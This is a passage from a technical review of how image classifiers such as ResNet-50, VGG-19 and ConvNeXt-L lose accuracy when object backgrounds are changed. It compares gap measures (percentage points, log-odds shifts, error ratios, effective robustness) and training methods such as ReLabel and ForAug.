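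The log-odds version follows from a simple model of the network's margin, which is its score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong class. The network is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose that margins across images follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with centre *x* and a standard width. The share of images with a positive margin is then *s*(*x*). If a strange background takes *d* off every margin, the share falls to *s*(*x* − *d*). In this model, a constant *d* means that the background lowers every network's margins by the same amount, and the gap shrinks in more accurate networks only because fewer of their margins are close to zero.

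When the log-odds shift *d* is small, the gap is roughly *d* × *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy. For a given shift, the gap is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. This matters for the 56-pixel objects that Fatima and colleagues tested. ConvNeXt-Base lost more accuracy points on them than the pretrained ResNet-50, but its log-odds shift was slightly smaller (1.76 versus 1.84).

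### The shift on ImageNet-9

The conversions below were calculated for this reference from the accuracies that Xiao and colleagues published. The second and third columns of numbers show the converted BG-Gap, and the last column shows the converted total drop.

| Network | BG-Gap | Log-odds shift | Error ratio | Total drop as a log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on nine classes* | | | | |
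| AlexNet | 22.0 points | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| ShuffleNet | 17.3 points | 1.06 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.3 points | 1.06 | 2.42 | 2.13 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 12.6 points | 1.00 | 2.34 | 2.28 |
| VGG16-BN | 13.0 points | 1.05 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| *Trained on ImageNet* | | | | |
| MobileNet-v3 | 13.6 points | 0.59 | 1.45 | 2.07 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 11.9 points | 0.62 | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.0 points | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.06 |
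| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 8.7 points | 0.50 | 1.48 | 2.13 |
| DPN-92 | 7.8 points | 0.52 | 1.53 | 2.17 |

The nine-class networks fit the sceptical argument almost exactly. Their BG-Gap falls from 22.0 to 13.0 points, but the log-odds shift stays between 1.00 and 1.06. Each shift has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.07 if the two accuracies behind it are treated as independent, so the five values are indistinguishable. With AlexNet's shift, VGG16-BN would have a gap of 12.1 points, slightly below its actual 13.0. The 100% limit on accuracy is enough to account for the whole improvement. This weakens the conclusion, suggested by the gaps in points, that stronger designs depend less on the background's class.

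The shift ranges from 0.37 to 0.62 across the five ImageNet-trained networks. A linear fit falls by 0.008 per point of ImageNet accuracy, with a standard error of 0.011, so there is no detectable trend. A modest trend could easily go unnoticed with only five networks.

The total drop looks even less like progress. Among the nine-class networks, it falls from 32.5 to 19.6 points, but the log-odds shift grows from 1.71 to 2.44 and the ratio of error rates grows from 3.4 to 9.2. VGG16-BN's error rate rises from 2.4% on untouched photographs to 22.0% on Mixed-Rand, a much larger relative increase than AlexNet's. VGG16-BN still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on every version of the images that contains the object, so I would not conclude that it is more fragile. But the log-odds scale doesn't support the claim that the stronger network is less sensitive to having the object cut out and moved,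 either.

### The shift on ImageNet-BG

The same conversion gives a different result for the ten convolutional networks in *ImageNet-BG*. The shifts in this table are measured from unaltered photographs to composites on real backgrounds, so they correspond to a total drop. The "real against plain" column gives the part of the shift that appears when a photographed scene or texture replaces a plain or noisy background.

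| Network | Loss on real backgrounds | Log-odds shift | Real against plain | Shift, best-rated classes | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.4 points | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 1.61 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 16.8 points | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 1.66 |
| MobileNetV3 | 24.3 points | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| VGG-19 | 16.1 points | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.68 |
| RegNetY-800MF | 19.3 points | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.90 |
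| Inception-v3 | 15.3 points | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 1.73 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.2 points | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 14.4 points | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.84 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 12.0 points | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 9.5 points | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.63 |

The shift falls twice, once after AlexNet and again at ConvNeXt-L. Between VGG-19 and EfficientNetV2-M, the loss shrinks by about a quarter, from 16.1 to 12.0 points, while the shift hardly changes (0.76 and 0.72). The limit on accuracy would produce most of that narrowing by itself. ConvNeXt-L loses 9.5 points, but it would lose 12.4 if it had VGG-19's shift. Its loss is 6.6 points smaller than VGG-19's, of which about 3.7 come from its higher accuracy and 2.9 from its smaller shift. The best-rated classes show the same pattern more strongly, with shifts of 0.56 to 0.63 for five of the six networks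 from VGG-19 to EfficientNetV2-M in the table, and 0.38 for ConvNeXt-L.

As with the losses in percentage points, ConvNeXt-L's advantage seems to have little to do with misleading backgrounds. The part of the shift measured between real and plain backgrounds is 0.23 for AlexNet, 0.21 for VGG-19 and 0.24 for ConvNeXt-L.

The ratio of error rates gives a less favourable picture. ConvNeXt-L's errors grow by a factor of 1.63 on real backgrounds and AlexNet's by 1.61, so by this measure there was no progress between 2012 and 2022.

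By contrast, the limit explains little on Li's composites. The classifiers averaged about 50% accuracy on random pairings of objects and backgrounds, and the weakest scored 33%. *a*(1 − *a*) is nearly flat in this range, at 0.22 for 33% and 0.25 for 50%, so a constant shift would give nearly constant losses. But the average loss on the hardest pairing shrank from 9.7 points for the least accurate group to 3.5 for classifiers with 82.0% to 83.8% ImageNet accuracy. For the limit alone to produce that change, the better group would need to score around 91% on the composites, which seems unlikely given the 50% average. Some of the narrowing on this test must therefore reflect a real difference in how the classifiers respond to backgrounds.

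### Networks of equal accuracy

EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their BG-Gaps are 11.9 and 6.0 points, so overall accuracy alone does not determine the gap. Some difference is expected because ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate on Mixed-Same. But with EfficientNet-b0's shift, ResNet-50 would have a gap of 10.9 points, so that higher accuracy does not explain the remaining 4.9 points.

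On ImageNet-BG, MobileNetV3 and VGG-19 also have similar accuracy on the unaltered photographs (75.8% and 76.3%), but they lose 24.3 and 16.1 points on real backgrounds. VGG-19 is a large network from 2014 and MobileNetV3 a small one from 2019, so newer designs don't always lose less accuracy. MobileNetV3's small size doesn't fully explain its larger loss, because ShuffleNetV2 is also meant for phones and loses only 16.8 points from a lower starting accuracy. Among the more accurate models, the transformer ViT-L falls between ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3 in accuracy but loses 18.0 points, about 4 more than either.

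These comparisons don't separate the effects of design and training, but they show that accuracy alone doesn't determine the gap. Among the ten convolutional networks on ImageNet-BG, a linear fit on accuracy explains 67% of the variation in the loss, or 59% without AlexNet. That leaves much of the variation for design and training to explain.

### Accuracy on the line

Outside backgrounds, there is good evidence that a model's overall accuracy predicts its performance on other tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, and tested each one on images of the kind it was trained on and on images from a different source. When they plotted the second accuracy against the first, the models in many cases fell close to a straight line below the diagonal, so accuracy on the new source was lower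 but almost perfectly predictable. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a test set that another team collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

The lines were straighter when the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Log-odds, a similar transform, also worked. On log-odds axes, a line with a slope of 1 is the constant-shift baseline, and a steeper line means that the shift shrinks as accuracy rises. Fitting the ten convolutional networks on ImageNet-BG gives a slope of 1.27, with a standard error of 0.09, so their shift shrinks on average. The evidence for this depends on AlexNet and ConvNeXt-L, the networks at the two ends of the range. Without them, the slope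 is 1.23 with a standard error of 0.22, which is compatible with a constant shift.

Across the ten networks, accuracy on unaltered photographs explains 96% of the variation in accuracy on composites, but only 67% of the variation in the percentage points lost. Accuracy on composites equals accuracy on photographs minus the loss, so most of its variation comes from accuracy on photographs, and a line fits the two accuracies closely even when the losses scatter. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that overall accuracy determines the background gap.

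Miller and colleagues also give a theoretical account of why the lines appear, in a setting simple enough to work through. There are two classes, and the images of each form a round Gaussian cloud, centred on *μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other, with spread *σ*. A classifier draws a flat boundary with direction *θ*, and its accuracy is

Φ(*θ* · *μ* / (*σ*‖*θ*‖)).

The new data shrink or stretch the centre by a factor *α*, move it a distance *β* in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by *γ*. The accuracy becomes

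Φ((*α* *θ* · *μ* + *β* *θ* · Δ) / (*γσ*‖*θ*‖)).

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any boundary direction chosen independently of it, so the term with Δ is close to zero. The remaining term is the old probit multiplied by *α*/*γ*. This factor is the same for every classifier, so the models lie on a line.

This model implies another kind of "no change", in which moving to new data multiplies a classifier's score by a fixed factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount. With a factor of 0.7, the value of *α*/*γ* in one of the paper's simulations, a classifier with 70% accuracy loses 5.7 points, one with 85% loses 8.4 and one with 95% loses 7.5. The gap could therefore grow and then shrink as accuracy rises, without any change in how the models work.

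The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. New backgrounds violate this assumption because training teaches networks to associate water with fish, and a composite that puts a fish on a lawn changes that cue. Miller and colleagues note that the line can fail when someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, and their data include other kinds of failure. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue slides scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Their test closest to a change of background uses camera traps at new locations, where angle and lighting also change. There the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

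### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

If accuracy on new data follows a line, then a fair test of a network is whether it lies above the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two invented models. The first falls from 80% to 75% on new images, and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is better on the new images, but it loses 14 points against 5, so a ranking by accuracy on new images would reward it for being accurate in general. They define effective robustness as

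*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model *f*'s accuracies on the standard and the new images, and *β* gives the accuracy on new images that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have. They estimate *β* from a line on log-odds axes, fitted to models without any special training for robustness. A model on the line has *ρ* = 0.

Taori and colleagues applied this to 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard ones ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Once they accounted for accuracy, differences in design hardly mattered. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and even those gained little. One trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same images fell slightly below the line. The pattern also held on ObjectNet, a collection of objects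 photographed in varied scenes, where accuracy explained 95% of the variation.

Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, because a training method might raise effective robustness (*ρ*) by lowering standard accuracy more than accuracy on new images. Relative robustness is a model's accuracy on new images with the method minus its accuracy on them without it. A useful method should improve both measures.

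A line fitted to the ten convolutional networks on ImageNet-BG can serve as a rough *β* for backgrounds. Relative to this line, MobileNetV3 has an effective robustness of −5.6 points, RegNetY-800MF −2.6 and the transformer ViT-L −4.0. ShuffleNetV2 is 2.8 points above the line, VGG-19 2.2 and ConvNeXt-L 1.8, or 2.4 if the line is fitted without ConvNeXt-L. So ConvNeXt-L, which has the smallest loss in the comparison, is about as far above the line as VGG-19, a network eight years older. Ten networks are few for fitting a line, and Taori and colleagues had 78, but the order of the networks by effective robustness clearly differs from their order by loss.

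They used mostly test sets that people had checked, so that an ideal classifier should do about as well on the new images as on the old. The composites in ImageNet-BG lack this safeguard. People may not recognise some of the cut-outs, so even an ideal classifier could have a gap on them.

### When a line is a sign of a weak test

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that these lines reflect the tests more than the models. A cue such as the background is a spurious correlation if it helps on the training data but fails elsewhere. They argue that on many popular test sets such cues don't become harmful, so a model that relies on them gains accuracy on both the original and the new data. According to Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*,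 the new data in a good test must reverse the misleading correlation or weaken it enough. When that happens, according to their analysis, the strong positive line disappears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's log-odds for the right class are the sum of a contribution from the object and one from the background. A weaker network gets 1.0 from the object and 0.5 from the background, and a stronger one gets 1.5 from each. With ordinary backgrounds they score 82% and 95%. The stronger network also does better on a test that keeps most of the ordinary backgrounds, so accuracy on that test rises with ordinary accuracy. If the test instead reverses the backgrounds so that they count against the right class, the log-odds are 0.5 and 0, and the stronger network does worse, scoring 50% against 62%. In general, accuracy on the reversed test rises with ordinary accuracy only if the object's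 contribution grows faster than the background's.

The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case in which relying on the wrong cue would be dangerous. Researchers trained a model to find collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model would score well on a test set full of treated patients. The researchers found accuracy on the line in many of the image sets they checked from two widely used collections.

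The objection is strong against using ImageNet-V2 as evidence about backgrounds. Its collectors followed ImageNet's procedure, so its boats are presumably still on water, and a network that relies heavily on water loses no accuracy there. The objection is weaker against the background tests. Mixed-Rand removes the link between background and class, and Mixed-Next puts a background from the wrong class behind every object, which comes close to the reversal that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for. Accuracy on both still rises with ImageNet accuracy. Li found the same relationship on a pairing chosen to be as hard as possible. On the new photographs, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on composites, both on the probit scale, was 0.87 over all combinations of object and background and 0.93 on the hardest pairing. No classifier that was reliably ahead of another over all combinations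 fell reliably behind it on the hardest pairing.

The criterion of Salaudeen and colleagues seems too strict for ImageNet-9. It treats a test as suspect if accuracy on it still rises linearly with standard accuracy. That can happen because the test never challenges the misleading cue, but also because better networks have learned more about objects. The way ImageNet-9's images are constructed rules out the first explanation, at least for backgrounds that differ between the nine broad classes.

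However, averages can hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic search to find subsets of standard test sets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. Their existence isn't surprising, since the search looks for them, but the paper reports that they are coherent in meaning and not random collections of images. Nobody seems to have published such a search for ImageNet-9 or ImageNet-BG, and ConvNeXt-L could do worse than older networks on some group of classes despite the overall trend in the gap.

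Wrong labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data together with features irrelevant to the task can make the relation between the two accuracies negative. The proof covers linear classifiers. ImageNet has ambiguous labels, but the rising lines on composites suggest that the effect doesn't dominate there.

### Why log-odds of an average can mislead

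Neither a constant nor a falling shift across networks proves whether they treat backgrounds alike, because the shift is calculated from accuracy averaged over thousands of images that differ in difficulty.

If networks become very accurate on some images but stay unreliable on others, the log-odds shift measured from their average accuracy will seem smaller, even if backgrounds affect each image as much as before. For example, two hypothetical networks both score 74.5%, and a new background lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly 1 on every image. The first network is equally likely to be right on every image, so its accuracy falls to 51.8%, a gap of 22.7 points. The second has a 99% chance of being right on half of the images and a 50% chance on the other half. Its accuracy falls to 97.3% on the easy half and 26.9% on the hard half, which gives an average of 62.1% and a gap of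 12.4 points. The shift calculated from the second network's average accuracy is 0.58, although the shift on each image is 1.

Backgrounds also don't affect all images alike. In *ImageNet-BG*, the shift on real backgrounds is 6.3 for maypoles and −0.9 for loudspeakers, which networks recognise better after the move. Both are outside the overall shift of 0.6 to 1.1. Averaging the shifts class by class would avoid some of this problem, but log-odds are infinite at 100% accuracy. On a selection of the networks, accuracy on unaltered photographs of wrecks and whistles is 100.0%, so their shifts can't be calculated without an arbitrary correction.

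The formula also assumes that a network could reach 100%. If some photographs have a wrong or arbitrary label, the true limit is lower, and the log-odds scale should stretch as accuracy nears that limit instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit were 92%. Dividing every accuracy by 0.92 before taking log-odds gives shifts of 1.13 for AlexNet, 0.94 for VGG-19 and 0.96 for ConvNeXt-L, so ConvNeXt-L's shift is no longer smaller than VGG-19's. The limit may also differ between photographs and composites, since cutting out an object removes other labelled things from the picture. I don't know of a measurement that settles this, so the evidence that ConvNeXt-L has a smaller shift depends on an assumption about labels as well as on the accuracies.

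### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right unit for someone who wants to know how many more mistakes a change of background will cause. A network that loses 9.5 points makes 95 more mistakes per thousand images, whatever its accuracy was before. The gap in points has shrunk, so more accurate networks make fewer extra mistakes, even where the gap shrank because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The ratio of error rates suits a user who already depends on a low error rate, such as someone whose staff can check a fixed number of mistakes a week and who wants to know how much more work a new site will bring.

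Log-odds are better for judging whether a network's sensitivity to backgrounds has changed, because they remove most of the effect of the limit. They are most reliable when both accuracies are well away from 0% and 100%. On ImageNet-9 they therefore suit the BG-Gap better than the total drop, which includes accuracy on the untouched photographs, where networks reach 97.6%. Effective robustness is better for comparing designs or training methods, because it measures a network against others of the same accuracy and doesn't assume that the shift is constant. It needs results for many ordinary networks on the same test, scored under the same rule.

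The most direct evidence would come from measuring each network's margin on individual images, with the same object placed over matching and random backgrounds. Researchers could then see how far the background moves the margin and how far from zero the margin started. Published accuracies only show how many margins crossed zero.

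## What else changes as accuracy rises

EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but very different BG-Gaps, so something besides ImageNet accuracy affects how much accuracy a network loses on a new background. It could be the network's design, size, training recipe, or training images. All four have changed since AlexNet, often together. Experiments that change only one of them are rarer than comparisons of published networks, but they show that training alone can widen or narrow the gap, sometimes with no change in ImageNet accuracy.

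### Why published networks are hard to compare

On the real backgrounds of *ImageNet-BG*, ConvNeXt-L loses 6.6 points less than VGG-19. It also has a newer design, more weights and a newer training recipe, any of which could explain the difference. In other comparisons, the training data differ too. The most accurate classifiers Li tested had extra training images, as did the strongest networks Sehwag and colleagues tested in 2020.

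Suppose that a network's loss on new backgrounds is

loss = *c* − *βD* − *γR*,

where *D* measures how advanced its design is and *R* how strong its training recipe is. If recipes improved in step with designs, so that *R* = *kD*, then

loss = *c* − (*β* + *γk*)*D*.

A line fitted to published networks estimates only the sum *β* + *γk*. With *k* = 1 and a sum of 6, the design could account for all of the narrowing (*β* = 6, *γ* = 0), or the recipe could (*β* = 0, *γ* = 6). It could also be that *β* = 10 and *γ* = −4, in which case newer recipes widen the gap and better designs more than offset the widening. Adding more networks doesn't separate the two effects while *D* and *R* rise together.

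Moayeri, whose study added noise to objects and backgrounds, says that comparing the models fairly is a primary challenge because they "operate very differently from one another at train and test time". The alternative is to vary either the training or the design while holding the other fixed.

### One ResNet-50, two training sets

Xiao and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s on ImageNet-9. The two are almost equally accurate on Original, but the BG-Gap is 6.0 points for the one trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 points for the one trained on the nine broad classes. The 100% limit on accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the log-odds shifts also differ widely.

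The networks are about equally accurate on Mixed-Rand, but the ImageNet network is 7.6 points less accurate on Mixed-Same. So its gap is smaller because a matching background helps it less, not because it is more accurate with a random one. Wide-ResNet-50x2 is a stronger example, because its ImageNet version has the smaller gap but is less accurate than the nine-class version by 8.9 points on Mixed-Same and 5.0 on Mixed-Rand.

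Xiao and colleagues tested whether more detailed labels could explain the smaller gap. The water behind two kinds of fish does little to help a network tell them apart, so detailed labels might make it rely more on the fish. The researchers selected 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine broad groups, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same images with the labels merged to different degrees. The network with all 144 labels had a BG-Gap of 13.3 points, 2.3 points smaller than the network with nine labels, and was slightly less accurate on Original. Label detail therefore seems to account for at most about a quarter of the 8.3-point difference, although the experiment used only 144 of the 370 ImageNet classes in the nine groups.

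The second candidate was the amount of training data. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on roughly 11,000 to 180,000 images, from a quarter of the size of the IN-9 training set to four times its size. Accuracy rose on every test set, but the BG-Gap barely changed. In another of their comparisons, however, a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9 had a gap of 20.2 points, while one trained on IN-9L, which has four times as many images, had a gap of 14.3. They call the effect of size slight, but the 5.9-point difference is well beyond chance. The two experiments used different training step sizes and different selections of classes, which may explain the disagreement.

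The gap in percentage points is smaller for the network trained on IN-9L than for the one trained on IN-9, but this probably comes from higher accuracy alone, since the log-odds shift is larger (1.06 versus 0.89). The extra images in IN-9L taught the network more about objects. Its accuracy rose from 42.2% to 55.8% on No-FG, where only the object's black silhouette remains, but only from 32.9% to 34.0% on Only-BG-B, where a black rectangle hides the shape. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger training sets allow networks to use shape more effectively.

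Another experiment used adversarial training, in which each step finds the small pixel changes that most increase the loss and then trains the network on the changed image. This didn't help. That isn't very surprising, since a new background changes many pixels by large amounts, and resistance to tiny changes doesn't necessarily carry over to large ones.

Xiao and colleagues call the remaining difference "an interesting empirical mystery". They suggest that the network may need more images of the nine groups than ImageNet contains, or that images from other classes may help. The second idea fits the pattern in the accuracies. ImageNet's other 630 classes include scenes such as "lakeside" and "seashore", so a network trained on all of ImageNet learns that water can be the answer as well as a sign of fish. Water would then help it less when the object is a fish, and the two ResNet-50s differ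 in this case. The training recipe may also differ. The ready-made ImageNet network had 77.6% accuracy, 1.5 points above PyTorch's original ResNet-50, while Xiao and colleagues trained the nine-class network themselves. Their experiments on labels, data size and pixel changes didn't test the effect of the other classes or of the training recipe.

### Training on random backgrounds

Training on Mixed-Rand was the only change found to narrow the gap more than training on ImageNet did. The table compares ResNet-50s trained on different versions of IN-9, each with the same number of images.

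| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 points |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 points |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 points |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | −4.8 points |
| Only-FG | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 11.7 points |

Training on random backgrounds nearly eliminates the gap but lowers accuracy on Original by 12.7 points. Most of that drop seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted images and testing on real photographs. The Mixed-Same network also trained on composites, but its backgrounds matched the object's class, so it could still learn from them. It scores 75.0% on Original, only 1.8 points above the Mixed-Rand network, a difference that could be chance.

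The same comparison shows that training on composites doesn't narrow the gap by itself. The Mixed-Same network's gap is 23.0 points, slightly larger than the gap after training on ordinary photographs. Breaking the link between background and class removes the gap.

Removing the background from training images altogether is less effective. A network trained on objects over black can't learn which scenes go with which classes, but it still has a gap of 11.7 points. It also isn't trained to tell an object from its surroundings, so it may treat any texture as part of the object. Grass, for example, resembles the fringes of grass that GrabCut leaves on some cut-outs in its training images. So a BG-Gap above zero doesn't always come from learned links between whole scenes and classes.

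The network trained on Mixed-Next learned a false rule from its training set, where, for example, every dog had a bird's background. It scores 78.1% on new images that follow the rule and 8.2% on Only-BG-T, which is worse than guessing. Its background gap is negative because, under this rule, a matching background counts against the right answer.

### Recipes that raise accuracy as well

Standard training can teach a network to identify objects by their backgrounds. On each pass through the data, it takes a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph's area and keeps the photograph's label whatever the crop shows. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 8% of these crops don't overlap the object's bounding box. That is about 100,000 crops per pass that show only surroundings but have the object's label. For example, a crop from a photograph labelled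 "ox" may show only a barn, which trains the network to associate barns with oxen.

The ReLabel method changes the label to fit the crop. An EfficientNet-L2, a large classifier also trained on 300 million other images, scores the classes at each position of a 15-by-15 grid over every training photograph. For each random crop, ReLabel averages the scores inside it and converts them into probabilities, which become the label. A crop of a barn then has a label that is mostly "barn".

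Yun and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with these labels and a second with the labels plus CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph onto another and divides the label in proportion to area. A third version also used 4 million extra images from the larger ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, on ImageNet-9 objects over backgrounds chosen to lower accuracy as much as possible, and on ImageNet-C, a test set covering 15 kinds of image damage.

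| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Most harmful backgrounds | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 77.5% | 25.9% | 27.9% |
| ReLabel | 78.9% | 34.6% | 28.1% |
| ReLabel and CutMix | 80.2% | 34.1% | 47.5% |
| ReLabel, CutMix and extra images | 81.2% | 36.0% | 54.2% |

ReLabel raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points and accuracy on the harmful backgrounds by 8.7 points. In log-odds, the background gain is about five times the ImageNet gain (0.41 against 0.08), so higher overall accuracy probably does not explain it. Adding CutMix then raised ImageNet accuracy by another 1.3 points and greatly improved results on damaged images, but did not help on backgrounds.

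These accuracies were measured on deliberately chosen backgrounds, so they can't be converted into BG-Gaps. A network might also have gained on matching backgrounds. The labels also contain knowledge from the 300 million extra images, so this isn't purely a change of training recipe. Yun and colleagues credit the location information in the labels for the gain on backgrounds, which is plausible given the problem with crops. But for their experiment without location information, they report only ImageNet accuracy, which fell from 78.9% to 78.5%.

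A later method goes back to composites. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, use one program to outline each object in ImageNet's training photographs and another to fill the hole that it leaves. They try up to three outlines per photograph and choose between them with six pretrained classifiers. If *p* is the classifiers' average probability for the right class on the cut-out object, *q* is the same average on the filled background, and *r* is the object's size relative to the background, the score is

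log *p* + log(1 − *q*) + 2 log(1 − |*r* − 0.1|).

A high score means the classifiers recognise the class from the object, not the background. The last term discourages very large cut-outs. During training, ForAug pastes each object at a random position and varying size onto a background from any class. It also mixes in more and more untouched photographs as training goes on.

Including untouched photographs seems to prevent the accuracy loss that comes from training on Mixed-Rand. Nauen and colleagues built up their method in steps on a small vision transformer that reaches 79.1% with ordinary training. When they pasted objects onto photographs that still contained another object, accuracy was 43.0%. Removing that other object and filling the gap raised accuracy to 68.7%, still 10.4 points below ordinary training, which is close to the loss that Xiao and colleagues' composites caused. Mixing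 in untouched photographs raised it to 81.2%. In this setting, accuracy was also higher with backgrounds from any class (81.4%) than with backgrounds from the object's own class (80.7%).

The gains were smaller for convolutional networks. Averaged over three training runs, ResNet-50 rose from 78.3% to 78.8% and ResNet-101 from 79.4% to 80.4%. Nauen and colleagues measured the background loss with *Corner Cases*, Fatima and colleagues' test that uses small pasted objects. For a 112-pixel object in the centre, ResNet-50's loss fell from 16.3 to 13.5 points and ResNet-101's from 17.4 to 15.0. At 56 pixels, both losses changed by less than a point.

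ForAug left the ImageNet accuracy of a second version of the small transformer, trained with a heavier recipe, almost unchanged (80.1% before, 80.0% after). But the model's background loss fell from 14.5 to 10.9 points for 112-pixel objects and from 25.7 to 20.5 for 84-pixel ones. The log-odds shift at 112 pixels also fell, from 0.65 to 0.50. This shows more clearly that a network can become less dependent on backgrounds without becoming more accurate on ImageNet, at least on a test that resembles its training images.

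ForAug changes the position and size of objects as well as their backgrounds, and the reported losses don't separate these effects. A network trained on small objects away from the centre may recognise them better everywhere and so need the background less. Nauen and colleagues also report a smaller total drop on ImageNet-9. In the text they claim this for all their models, but in the plot's caption only for transformers, so the *Corner Cases* losses are stronger evidence for ResNets.

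### Five versions of ResNet-50

Fatima and colleagues tested three versions of ResNet-50 on *Corner Cases*, and Nauen and colleagues added two more. The table lists all five in order of ImageNet accuracy and shows how many points each loses when a centred object's own background is replaced with a random one.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
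| Plain | 76.1% | 29.9 | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| Moderately altered images | 78.3% | 25.6 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| Moderately altered images and ForAug | 78.8% | 24.9 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| Ready-made weights | 80.2% | 34.0 | 38.8 | 16.6 |
| Heavily altered images | 80.3% | 36.0 | 32.4 | 27.8 |

The second and third rows come from Nauen and colleagues. Small differences in how the two teams ran the test could shift the numbers slightly, but probably not enough to hide the pattern. The network's design is the same in every row, yet the loss at 112 pixels ranges from 13.5 to 27.8 points, about as wide as the range Fatima and colleagues found across different designs. The loss doesn't fall as accuracy rises. The two most accurate versions differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet but by 11.2 points in their loss at 112 pixels, and both lose more at the smaller sizes than the plain version does.

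Some other part of the heavy recipe, or a combination of parts, is a better candidate than CutMix for explaining the losses. The recipe's CutMix step blends training images together, and a pasted rectangle that covers a quarter of the picture gets a quarter of the label. A 112-pixel object on a random background also covers a quarter of the picture, so a network trained with CutMix might favour the background's class. But Nauen and colleagues also trained with CutMix, and their ResNet-50 has one of the smaller losses. CutMix also made hardly any difference on the harmful backgrounds when Yun and colleagues added it to ReLabel.

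Across published networks, a newer recipe can widen or narrow the gap. Comparing VGG-19 with ConvNeXt-L may therefore understate the design's contribution if ConvNeXt-L's recipe widened the gap, and overstate it if the recipe narrowed the gap.

### Larger versions of the same design

Nauen and colleagues also trained several sizes of each design with the same recipe. The next table shows the networks they trained without ForAug, along with the same *Corner Cases* losses as before. They used the lighter recipe for the ResNets. The Swin networks are transformers that process an image in small windows.

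| Network | Recipe | ImageNet | 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | lighter | 78.3% | 25.6 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| ResNet-101 | lighter | 79.4% | 27.4 | 23.8 | 17.4 |
| Swin, tiny | lighter | 77.9% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 13.5 |
| Swin, small | lighter | 79.4% | 22.9 | 20.1 | 14.7 |
| Vision transformer, small | lighter | 79.1% | 30.2 | 25.5 | 15.7 |
| Vision transformer, base | lighter | 77.6% | 23.9 | 24.2 | 18.4 |
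| Vision transformer, large | lighter | 75.3% | 18.0 | 21.4 | 19.7 |
| Vision transformer, small | heavier | 80.1% | 33.2 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Vision transformer, base | heavier | 81.9% | 32.3 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Vision transformer, large | heavier | 79.3% | 28.7 | 25.4 | 16.8 |

ResNet-101 is 1.1 points more accurate than ResNet-50 but loses slightly more accuracy at every object size. The differences are between 1 and 2.4 points, and accuracies on this test often vary by half a point or more between training runs, so depth may have no effect. Bersch and colleagues also found similar losses for the two networks with published weights. The larger Swin is also more accurate than the smaller one, but its losses aren't clearly smaller. So a modest rise in accuracy from a larger network doesn't seem to narrow the gap, although two sizes per family are a limited test.

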